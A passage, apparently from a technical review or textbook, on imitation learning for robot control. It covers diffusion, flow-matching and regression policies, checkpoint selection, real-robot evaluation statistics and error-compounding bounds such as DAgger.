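Sampling the components of an action in order, each conditioned on the earlier ones, matters when they depend on each other. In the earlier example, two thirds of the drivers pass the obstacle on one side or the other at 10 metres per second, and the rest stay straight and stop. A policy that samples steering and speed independently goes straight ahead at 10 metres per second in 1/3 × 2/3, or two ninths, of cases. An autoregressive policy that has already sampled "straight" samples a speed of zero, but it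 needs one pass through the network for each token. *ActionCodec2* (2026) notes that such a policy is an ordinary language model, so developers can reuse existing software, and that it trains faster than a model with a separate flow-matching head.

Another method gives the policy a hidden code for the style of the action. During training, an encoder turns the expert's recorded chunk of actions into a code, and the policy reconstructs the chunk from the code and the observation. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, so at run time, when there is no expert action to encode, the policy can use a random code from that distribution. ACT is trained this way but sets the code to zero at run time.

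If the penalty is too strong, the code carries no information about which option the expert chose. Datres and colleagues prove that the information in the code is at most C/β, where β is the weight of the penalty and C is a constant. They conclude that ACT's default weight of 10 is likely to produce a policy with only one way of acting.

### Implicit cloning

In 2021 Pete Florence and colleagues proposed *implicit behavioural cloning*. Their network doesn't output an action. It takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a number, the *energy* E(o, u), which should be low for actions the expert would take. Training compares the recorded action u with randomly chosen alternatives ũⱼ:

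loss = −ln [ exp(−E(o, u)) / (exp(−E(o, u)) + Σⱼ exp(−E(o, ũⱼ))) ].

This loss falls when the recorded action gets a lower energy than the alternatives. To act, the policy scores many candidate actions, keeps the best, tries variations of them, and executes the action with the lowest energy.

At the obstacle where 60% of drivers steer left (−1) and 40% steer right (+1), the energy function has two low points. The left one is lower by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and straight ahead has high energy, so the policy goes left. If a small change in the scene makes the right side better, the lowest point moves from −1 to +1 and the action changes abruptly, even though the energies change smoothly. Florence and colleagues argued that this made implicit policies better than ordinary regression both at sudden switches and when several actions are valid.

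But every action requires a search, and a limited number of random alternatives covers very little of the space when a chunk has hundreds of components. Cheng Chi and colleagues later reported that this sparse coverage made training unstable.

### Diffusion policies

Chi and colleagues' own method, Diffusion Policy (2023), adapts the technique behind many image generators. It trains a network to remove noise from action chunks:

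1. Take a recorded chunk u and its observation o.
2. Choose a noise level k at random and mix the chunk with Gaussian noise ε, which gives √αₖ u + √(1 − αₖ) ε. The number αₖ is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot.
3. Give the network the noisy chunk, k and o, and train it to predict ε with the squared loss.

At run time, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, until an action chunk remains. Different starting noise can lead to different chunks.

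Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 12 tasks. They credited diffusion with handling several valid actions, coping with long action chunks and training stably. The ability to handle several valid actions became the standard explanation for the success of generative policies. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) still contrasts regression, which merges valid actions into a compromise, with diffusion and flow matching, which recover the full distribution.

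### Flow matching

*Flow matching* has a simpler training objective and usually needs fewer steps. It draws a straight line from a random noise sample z to a recorded action u. The point at time t on this line, with t between 0 and 1, is

uₜ = (1 − t)z + tu,

and a point moving along the line has the constant velocity u − z. A network v learns to predict this velocity from the point, the time and the observation:

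loss = E‖v(uₜ, t, o) − (u − z)‖².

The average is over demonstrations, noise samples and times. To produce an action, the policy draws a noise sample and adds v/N to it at each of N small steps. The flow time t is unrelated to time on the road, since the car doesn't move until all N steps are complete.

The loss is squared error again, so the network learns an average velocity. At the obstacle, many lines cross near the middle, some heading for −1 and others for +1. With Gaussian noise, the ideal velocity at point x and time t works out as

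v = (m − x)/(1 − t), where m = tanh(xt/(1 − t)² − 0.203).

The number m is the average recorded action among all lines through that point, and 0.203 is half of ln(0.6/0.4). The table shows how two noise samples change over four steps.

| Flow time | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

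At the start, m is −0.2 for both samples, the same compromise that made the regression policy crash. As the noise fades, each sample's position becomes a better indicator of which action it is heading for, and the two samples separate. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) explains that a flow policy can represent several options because its starting point is random. The flow policy's squared loss still averages, just as regression does.

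*ScaleVLA* saves time by running the largest part of its network once per action chunk and repeating only the action head, for four steps.

### The same network with and without noise

Early comparisons between generative and regression policies often gave the generative policy a newer network as well. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes by comparing flow policies with regression versions that used the same network but had both the noise and the flow time set to zero. They ran the comparison on 28 benchmarks, with inputs that included exact states, camera images, 3D point clouds and written instructions. They used three network designs for single tasks and fine-tuned π₀, a pretrained robot model, for the multi-task benchmark LIBERO. The flow policies took nine steps per prediction.

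With the best design for each method, regression did about as well as flow on most benchmarks, whether the input was exact states or images. Flow was more than 5% better on only a few tasks, all of which needed high precision. On Tool Hang, where the robot must assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, success averaged 0.58 for regression and 0.78 for flow. The choice of network often mattered more than the choice between regression and flow.

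Pan and colleagues then looked for evidence that flow policies succeed by representing several options. They drew many actions from trained flow policies in states where an expert could reasonably do different things, including one in Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round either side of it. In each state, the samples formed a single cluster. Executing the average of 64 samples also barely affected performance on these tasks, whereas averaging in the obstacle example would again cause a crash.

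| Action executed | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| From zero starting noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| From random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In a third test, they replaced the human demonstrations of Tool Hang with rollouts of a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so the new expert had only one action for each observation. Flow still outperformed regression, 0.72 to 0.64, but the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variation in the human demonstrations may explain part of the original difference. The new expert was itself a flow policy, which may have made it easier for another flow policy to copy.

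Another possible explanation is that repeated steps let a flow policy respond more sharply to small changes in the observation. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this sensitivity for distributions with a single peak. If a change in the observation alters the network's velocity by at most L times the size of the change, it alters the final action by at most L√(1 + 1/κ) times that size. For a Gaussian, 1/κ is the variance, so with a variance of 1 the extra factor is only about 1.4, even with infinitely many steps. In measurements on trained policies, regression policies were more sensitive than flow policies.

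Regression policies also completed the subtasks of the kitchen benchmark in about as many different orders as flow policies did. A regression policy can do this without any randomness because slightly different observations can lead it to different actions. With high-dimensional inputs and few demonstrations, two experts rarely take different actions from the same observation, so neither kind of policy has much need to average them.

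### A regression policy with two steps

To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built policies with only some of the features of flow. Their *minimal iterative policy* makes a guess and then corrects it. It uses one network for both steps, trained with the loss

E[‖π(o, 0, 0) − u‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9u + 0.1z, 0.9) − u‖²].

The first term is ordinary regression. In the second, the network also receives a slightly noisy copy of the correct action and learns to restore it. At run time there is no correct action to copy, so the policy uses its own first guess:

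u₁ = π(o, 0, 0), then u₂ = π(o, 0.9u₁, 0.9).

At the obstacle, the ideal first guess is −0.2, so the second step receives −0.18. In training, its inputs lay close to −0.9 and +0.9. Since −0.18 is nearer to −0.9, the ideal second step returns −1, and the car passes on the left. A real network would have had almost no training data near −0.18, so it might not return −1, but the example shows how a second step can turn a compromise into an action the expert took.

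The policy always gives the same action for the same observation rather than learning a distribution, but it matched flow on the hard single-task benchmarks with two passes through the network instead of nine. It also did well on LIBERO. The table shows the LIBERO success rates in per cent.

| Task set | Regression, squared loss | Regression, absolute loss | Flow | Minimal iterative policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
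| Object | 92.6 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 95.8 |
| Goal | 94.6 | 88.0 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Spatial | 97.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 78.0 | 62.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

Squared-loss regression averages 90.6%, flow 92.5% and the two-step policy 92.7%. Absolute-loss regression averages only 85.4%. Kim, Finn and Liang got 95.3% on this benchmark with the same loss and a different model, so the other design choices evidently matter a great deal.

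The two-step policy needs both its second step and the noise added during training. A one-step policy trained with the noise did no better than plain regression, and a two-step policy trained without it did worse than plain regression. The likely reason is that without noise the second step receives exactly 0.9u, so the network can reach zero loss by dividing by 0.9, which at run time just returns the first guess. Pan and colleagues compare this noise to noise injection during demonstrations, since it teaches the network to recover from its own imperfect guesses. Training only the final output, without a target for the first guess, also did worse than plain regression.

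Regression, flow and the two-step policy had the same validation loss on held-out demonstrations of Tool Hang, but their actions differed in states slightly off the expert's path. Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot and measured how much of each predicted action lay outside the range of combinations that the expert used in nearby states. This part was smaller for flow and the two-step policy than for regression. They call staying within that range *manifold adherence* and suspect that it matters for precise tasks, where errors in some directions do much more harm than errors in others. They don't know why repeated steps produce it.

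### Regression falls behind on large mixtures of tasks

These experiments mostly trained policies on one simulated task at a time. The LIBERO test covered 130 tasks, but it started from π₀, which its developers had already trained as a flow policy. Pan and colleagues therefore left open how much the distribution matters in multi-task training. They describe generative policies as uniquely suited to multi-task pretraining in their introduction.

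Standard benchmarks may also be too easy to test whether a policy can represent several options. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct options the demonstrations contain for each state, using chunks of 30 actions. The average was 1.03 for LIBERO and 1.01 for Push-T, although researchers had often used Push-T for this purpose. On a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, the estimate was 2.27. A regression policy averaged the two ways and never succeeded. One of the generative policies learned only one way and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a policy had to avoid averaging but didn't have to learn both ways.

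*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, reports the clearest contrary result. It compares different action heads on a pretrained vision-language model, with each version trained on the same mixture of eight datasets, from simulated kitchens to real robots. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, regression succeeded 38.8% of the time and flow 52.7%. With a stronger pretrained model, the figures were 42.4% and 58.2%.

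Part of this gap may come from *classifier-free guidance*, which only the flow policy used. The developers blank out the observation in a tenth of the training examples, so the network also learns to predict velocities without it. At run time, the policy exaggerates the effect of the observation:

v = (1 + λ)v(with observation) − λv(without observation),

where λ sets the strength. Yi and colleagues reported the best setting they had tried for flow. They didn't guide regression, because its only output is an average, and guidance would just push that average further from the average of the whole dataset.

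Another weakness of regression in these tests was that its predicted chunk changed only 58% as much as the expert's when the scene moved on by four time steps. The figure was 63% for flow and 94% for a policy that chose a bin for every action component. Regression's movements were also much smoother than the expert's. The average prediction error did not reflect these differences, and it again had no consistent relation to success.

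The policy that used bins chose each bin independently, so it could combine incompatible choices, as in the steering and speed example. It succeeded only 27.1% of the time, but guidance raised this to 49.2%. A *discrete flow* policy, which starts from random bins and revises them over several steps, reached 53.9%, slightly more than ordinary flow.

Yi and colleagues doubt that variety explains these results, because guidance made the policies' actions less varied, yet success rose. Their findings are consistent with Pan and colleagues' view that repeated steps matter more than reproducing the full distribution, but they also show that one-step regression can perform much worse when a model learns many tasks at once.

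The size of the network may matter too. In *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), regression was the best training objective at an early stage of development, scoring 85.4% on one set of LIBERO tasks against 74.6% for simple bins. Flow matching overtook it as the rest of the model improved. Pan and colleagues had also found that regression did relatively well with the smallest networks and gained less from larger ones. There is also a theoretical argument for more complex policies, based on how errors grow over a rollout.

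### When a robot needs more than one option

A single good action is enough for most rollouts, but some methods need varied samples. A robot can draw several action chunks from its policy, score them with a second network and execute the best one, but this helps little if the chunks are nearly identical. Reinforcement learning after cloning also needs variety, because it can only strengthen actions that the policy sometimes tries.

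Generative policies don't automatically reproduce the variety in their demonstrations. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports training on a task where the robot could turn a block clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise examples, yet in all ten training runs the policy learned to turn the block almost always in one direction. That direction differed between runs, so the task didn't favour either.

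Chew Chia and colleagues trace the problem to how people record demonstrations. A recording shows one action for each observation, even if the expert could have chosen others, and a flexible network can memorise that pairing. They tested this on an artificial task with four valid options. With 1,000 recorded actions, each for a different observation, the policy used only one option per observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. With the same number of actions spread over only 10 observations, 100 for each, the policy used all four options about equally. With 100,000 recorded actions, one per observation was enough, because the network could no longer memorise them all and had to learn from similar observations.

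One proposal is to ask the expert for several actions from exactly the same state. In a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from the resulting policy included three of the four possible grasps, while ten from an ordinary policy all used the same one. Choosing the best of several samples also improved the new policy much more than an ordinary one trained on the same amount of data. But the method needs an expert that can answer repeatedly from one state, such as a planning program or a person using a simulator that can be reset.

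Representing many options can also introduce bad actions. A smooth network turns similar noise samples into similar actions, so some samples between those that lead left and those that lead right may lead straight ahead. Datres and colleagues prove that a policy can give many widely separated options a reasonable probability only if its output changes sharply with the noise somewhere. On two navigation tasks with 16 valid routes each, their generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a diffusion policy for city driving could choose between left and right but drove inconsistently, so the paper adds a regression output during training to steady what the network learns.

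MARS Policy adds randomness only where the demonstrations vary. It starts each flow from a mixture of noise and the robot's recent actions,

start = (1 − w) × recent actions + w × noise,

and a small network chooses a weight w for each action component. At a junction, w should be close to 1, and in a narrow passage close to 0. On four real tasks, Jia and colleagues report a 16.67% improvement in average success over ordinary flow matching and an 83% reduction in the time needed to compute each action.

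## Fitting the policy and testing it

Once engineers have chosen a policy's inputs, outputs, loss and representation, they still have to fit it to the demonstrations and find out whether it works. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Scale every input and action to a similar range.
2. Set aside some whole demonstrations for validation, and train on the rest.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters for thousands of steps, saving a copy, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals.
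4. Choose a checkpoint.
5. Run it on the task and count how often it succeeds.

The last two steps are difficult. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations is easy to compute, but choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error often gives the wrong one. Success on a real robot is slow to measure and varies a lot by chance.

### Scaling inputs and actions

Suppose a policy outputs a joint angle in degrees and a gripper opening in metres, and the gripper opens to at most 0.08 metres. An error of one degree adds 1 to the squared loss, but opening the gripper fully instead of closing it adds only 0.0064. Training would improve the predicted angle and barely change the predicted gripper opening.

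In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute scales each value x by

y = 2(x − p₂)/(p₉₈ − p₂) − 1,

where p₂ and p₉₈ are the 2nd and 98th percentiles of that quantity in the data, and then clips y to between −1.5 and 1.5. With percentiles at 10 and 30 centimetres, a value of 25 centimetres becomes 0.5, and a stray reading of 60 centimetres becomes 1.5 instead of 4. The team's policies predict positions relative to the hand's current pose, so actions later in a chunk spread over a wider range. Each time step in the chunk therefore gets its own percentiles, which preserves fine detail in the next few actions.

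The software reverses the scaling at run time, so it must use the same percentiles. After finishing their evaluations, the team found that their code had scaled some pretraining data with the percentiles of a different dataset. In a smaller rerun in simulation, correcting the error had little effect in familiar conditions but improved the policy's performance in unfamiliar ones.

### Why whole demonstrations have to be held out

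A 17-second demonstration recorded at 30 frames a second has about 500 frames. If an engineer holds out a random tenth of them, about 99% of the held-out frames still have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. Neighbouring images are almost identical, and if the policy predicts chunks of 100 actions, their target chunks share 99 actions.

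If frames from the same demonstration appear in both the training and validation sets, a lookup table that returned the action chunk of the nearest training frame would have a very low validation error, even if it failed whenever someone moved the object. Holding out whole demonstrations prevents this, because the held-out runs have their own object positions and hand movements. Similarly, if a robot has to work in new kitchens, the engineer should hold out whole kitchens, because demonstrations from one kitchen share its lighting and furniture.

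### Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss

In most supervised learning, engineers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested this rule in simulation, where it is practical to run many rollouts. They ran 50 rollouts at regular points during training, so they could compare the checkpoint with the lowest loss to the one that performed best. They repeated each training run with three random seeds. The table shows success rates for a cloned policy with a memory of recent observations.

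| Task | Best checkpoint | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 64.0% | 0.7% |

These runs held out 30% of the demonstrations. With the more usual 10%, selecting a checkpoint by validation loss or taking the last one gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's. Validation loss was lowest early in training, and the success rate often kept rising long after the loss had started to rise.

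The "best" figures somewhat overstate performance. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70% and each was tested on 50 rollouts, the highest score would average about 83% purely by luck. But this effect is too small to explain a gap between 80.7% and 2.7%.

Overconfidence may be part of the explanation. The policies output a mixture of Gaussians, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a single Gaussian, leaving out a constant, an error of 0.2 in the mean gives a loss of −0.61 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 5.0 if it is 0.05. A robot that executes the mean does the same thing in both cases.

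### Four policies on one robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four types of policy on a real SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. One person recorded 225 demonstrations by teleoperation. Cowling set 25 aside and arranged the other 200 in nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200.

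ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. The other two policies, SmolVLA and the much larger π0.5, were vision-language-action models already trained on other robot data. Cowling trained most of the four policies several times with different random seeds and tested each on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The study includes 1,340 scored rollouts, most of them in the main comparison below.

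| Policy | 12 demos | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, all of the action expert trained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| π0.5, small adapters trained | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

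Pretraining helped a lot when there were few demonstrations. The pretrained π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time after 12 demonstrations and 70% after 25, then stayed near 70%. ACT started at 1 success in 40 attempts (2.5%) and reached 37 in 40 (92.5%) with 100 demonstrations. That put it ahead of π0.5, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

The two policies also failed at different points in the task. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper away from the ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball more often but frequently dropped it, and with 100 it seldom made either mistake. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 rollouts but carried it in only 28 to 31.

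### The same model with two fine-tuning recipes

The two π0.5 rows in the table share the same pretrained model, demonstrations, number of training steps and learning rate, but Cowling trained different weights in each. One recipe used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin, trained matrices, W + BA. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and thin matrices of width 32, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of a million. Cowling added such adapters to some of the matrices in every layer of the action expert, the part of the network that produces actions. The adapters amounted to 0.07% of the model's weights. The other recipe trained the whole action expert, which has 16.7% of the weights.

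π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts with the adapters and in 130 of 200 with the full action expert. Among the other policies, only ACT gained more from having 200 demonstrations instead of 12. Someone who tried only the adapters might have concluded that π0.5 doesn't work on this arm.

The adapters had probably learned too little, because raising their learning rate tenfold took one model from 0 to 5 successes in 10. The problem didn't show in the training loss. In a pilot run, the loss had been flat from about step 4,000 to step 12,000, so Cowling chose to stop training at step 6,000.

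### What the comparison can't separate

Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps whatever the size of the dataset, so training on 200 demonstrations used each frame about 17 times less often than training on 12. For π0.5, this meant about 2 passes through the data instead of 31. Its plateau near 70% and ACT's plateau after 100 demonstrations could each be a real ceiling or the result of too little training.

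The tests also took place in about half the light of the recordings, and different policies ran on different days. The light was dimmest for π0.5, so the comparison with ACT may be slightly unfair to π0.5. The study covers one task on one arm. It used one recipe for most policies and did not tune their settings, so it compares them more or less as supplied, and careful tuning might change their ranking.

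### How a policy learns to stay still

Cowling's demonstrations began before the operator had started moving. Diffusion Policy, trained on these recordings, never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts.

To test whether the stillness was the cause, Cowling cut it from the beginning of every demonstration. The median cut was 2.8 seconds, and the cuts removed 17.4% of all frames. Diffusion Policy, trained with the same recipe on the trimmed recordings, failed to start in only 15 of 150 rollouts. It succeeded in 49 of the 150, compared with 3 of 110 before the trimming. In case the robot had changed in the meantime, Cowling also retrained a policy on the original recordings and tested it alongside those trained on the trimmed recordings. It failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts.

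That is strong evidence that the idle frames caused the freezing, although the two groups did not have exactly the same seeds. But idle frames don't always cause freezing. Two more models, trained on the original recordings with weight averaging, started in 12 of 20 rollouts.

As with the demonstrators who paused at a drawer handle, the cause is that the images don't show when the pause will end. At 30 frames a second, 2.8 seconds is 84 frames. In 83 of them the next command is to stay at the rest position, and in the last it is to move, say, 2 degrees away. A single-step policy trained with absolute loss therefore stays at rest, and one trained with squared loss commands a position only 0.024 degrees away.

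Chunks help only if they are long enough to include the first movement. Diffusion Policy predicted 48 actions here, or 1.6 seconds, so for the first 36 of the 84 frames, every action in its target was to stay still. ACT predicted 100 actions, or 3.3 seconds, which usually included the start of the movement. It never froze.

This explanation is incomplete, because π0.5 and SmolVLA both predicted only 50 actions, yet π0.5 never froze either and SmolVLA froze in 94 of 200 rollouts. Random sampling should also have got Diffusion Policy moving again. It executed 24 actions at a time, and a chunk that starts in the last 24 of the 84 frames includes some movement. A policy that had learned this mixture of still and moving chunks would have sampled a moving one within a few attempts. Diffusion Policy had about 37 attempts in each rollout, so it evidently hadn't learned the mixture.

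The TRI LBM Team found similar idle frames in its own recordings and removed everything before the gripper had moved 5 centimetres or turned 15 degrees. In simulation, this helped policies trained on a single task, but a policy trained on many tasks performed worse and more often started a task nobody had asked for. The team therefore kept the idle frames for pretraining and removed them for later training on individual simulated tasks.

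### Failures that held-out demonstrations can't show

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the errors of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real-robot rollouts. The error was the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions, over the steps the robot would execute before predicting again. Each checkpoint came from the end of its training run, so the study doesn't show whether success changes with the error during training.

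For each type of policy, checkpoints with lower errors tended to succeed more often. But training on more demonstrations both lowered the error and raised the success rate, and the number of demonstrations alone predicted success just as well as the error did. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often.

Across policy types, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This comparison is partly unfair, because predictions get worse further into the future, and Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps and ACT over 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because both execute 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded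 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Counting only rollouts in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%.

Nearly all of that gap therefore came from freezing, which held-out demonstrations can't reveal because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Freezing also scores well on the opening frames of these recordings, where staying still is correct. Among SmolVLA rollouts where the robot did start moving, lower error was associated with higher success, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

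*RACE* (2026) points out that average error also counts deviations from which the robot can recover. Reducing those lowers the error without raising success. The paper proposes a different score, which ranked checkpoints better in simulation and on real tasks.

### Why the loss can rise while the actions improve

The results for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA also depended on whether Cowling measured the training loss or the error in the final action. Their held-out loss rose to between two and five times its starting value, while their action error stayed about level with small datasets and fell by up to 29% with large ones. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

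The formula for flow matching, which SmolVLA uses, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has memorised the action m for some situation, and the held-out demonstrator did u instead. At flow time t, the network's velocity points to m and the correct one points to u, so they differ by

(u − m)/(1 − t).

If u is 1.1 and m is 1, the final action is wrong by only 0.1, but the velocity at t = 0.9 is wrong by 1. A less thoroughly trained network doesn't yet predict m consistently, so at t = 0.9 its output depends more on its input, which is already close to u. Its loss is therefore lower, even if the actions it produces from pure noise are worse.

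ACT doesn't have this problem because its loss is an error in the actions. Cowling concludes that held-out action error helps in deciding when to stop training and in spotting broken runs, but choosing between policies still requires rollouts.

### How many rollouts a claim needs

Each rollout either succeeds or fails, so a measured success rate is uncertain in the same way as an opinion poll. If a policy succeeds in a fraction p of n independent rollouts, the *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for its true success rate:

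(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

A policy that succeeds in seven of ten test rollouts could have a true success rate below one half, or it could rarely fail. Running ten times as many rollouts only narrows the confidence interval for the success rate to about a third of its width.

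Repeated tests on the robot show how large this uncertainty is. In 12 cases, Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice on the same ten arrangements, and the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes in 10. A third of the arrangements gave a different outcome the second time, almost as many as expected if every outcome were independent. With ten rollouts each, the scores of two policies need to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

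Smaller improvements take far more rollouts to detect. An experiment needs about 36 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 50% and 80%, and about 290 if the rates are 70% and 80%. Yet robotics studies typically run between 10 and 60, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025).

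When a result is unclear, running a few more trials and testing again makes false positives more likely, because every additional test is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. If two policies are equally good and a researcher tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once is about 14%. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that can be repeated after each pair of trials while keeping the total risk of a false positive below a chosen limit. The number of successes so far determines whether to stop or continue. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

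### Blind tests

More rollouts don't help if the tests favour one policy. Cowling scored the rollouts knowing which policy was running, and later checked the scores against the robot's recordings. Cowling found 27 errors in the 1,340 scores, and correcting them reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463.

The TRI LBM Team used stricter controls when it compared single-task policies with "large behavior models", which it first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations. For each starting arrangement of the objects, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Between runs, the evaluator reset the objects by matching the camera view to a stored image. The team ran 50 real rollouts for each task, policy and condition, 1,800 in all. It compared success rates with a sequential test and applied a stricter threshold when there were more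 than two policies. Three policies require three pairwise comparisons, so each has to be significant at the 1.7% level instead of 5%.

Over all the tasks combined, models with broad pretraining and further training on the task at hand did better than the single-task policies. In setting a breakfast table, such a model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. But many differences on individual tasks were too small to establish even with 50 rollouts. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, and that choices such as how to scale the data often matter more than the new method being tested.

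Its own intervals don't account for variation between training runs, because they describe particular trained models. In Cowling's study, one Diffusion Policy trained on 100 trimmed demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 10 rollouts. Another, trained with the same demonstrations and settings but a different random seed, failed in all 20.

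## From prediction error to performance

Cowling's tests showed that a policy can predict held-out actions well and still fail on the robot. Theorists have tried to work out how much worse than the expert's a policy's rollouts can be if it seldom departs from the expert on the expert's own states. The answer depends on whether the machine can recover from a mistake and whether the actions are discrete, like words, or continuous, like steering angles.

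### One mistake for the rest of the run

Suppose a car drives along a road beside a deep ditch. It earns one point for every step on the road and nothing once it is in the ditch, because it can't get out again. The expert never drives into the ditch. The clone does so with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, so it is still on the road after step t with probability (1 − ε)^t. Over a run of H steps, it loses on average

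Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)^t]

points, where t goes from 1 to H.

| Steps in the run | Points lost if a mistake is permanent | Points lost if a mistake costs one step | εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

When the run is ten times longer, permanent mistakes ruin 75 times as many steps, because the car has ten times as many chances to go wrong and each early mistake ruins ten times as many steps.

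Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a loss of about εH² is the worst case for any task that pays at most one point per step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, outline the argument. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone disagrees with a deterministic expert at step t of the expert's runs, and let ε be the average of these. Now start the expert and the clone in the same state and give them the same luck, such as the same gusts of wind. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement. This happens at step t with probability at most εₜ, and from then on the clone can lose at most one point on each of the H − t + 1 remaining steps. The total loss is therefore at most

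Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ εH².

It also can't exceed H, the most points a run can earn.

### Letting the expert correct the learner

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Clone the demonstrations as usual.
2. Let the learned policy act, and record the states it reaches.
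3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again, and repeat from step 2.

If the clone tends to drift towards the ditch, the dataset soon contains the expert's corrections near the edge. This helps only if corrections are still possible there. *Recoverability* measures how much a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

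μ = max [Q(x, π_E(x)) − Q(x, a)].

Here Q(x, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state x and letting the expert act from then on, and the maximum is taken over all states, actions and time steps. If a wrong turn loses one point and the expert can then steer back, μ is 1. In the ditch example μ is close to H, because no expert can drive the car out.

Suppose the learner chooses from |Π| policies, one of which is the expert's, and learns from n runs. Ignoring constant factors, the classical guarantee for cloning is a loss of at most H² log|Π|/n, and the guarantee for DAgger is a loss of at most μH log|Π|/n. DAgger's guarantee is better by a factor of H when mistakes are easy to correct, but is the same as cloning's when they are permanent.

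### Counting runs instead of steps

The classical bound covers any policy with a given error, including policies that cloning would never choose. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which some policy with error ε loses about εH² points. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning loses nothing on that task after a single demonstration.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) obtains a much better guarantee by counting runs that contain a mistake instead of individual mistakes. Let ρ be the probability that the clone disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in a run, and let R be the maximum total reward of a run. The clone matches the expert's reward in runs without a disagreement and falls short by at most R in the others, so its expected shortfall is at most Rρ.

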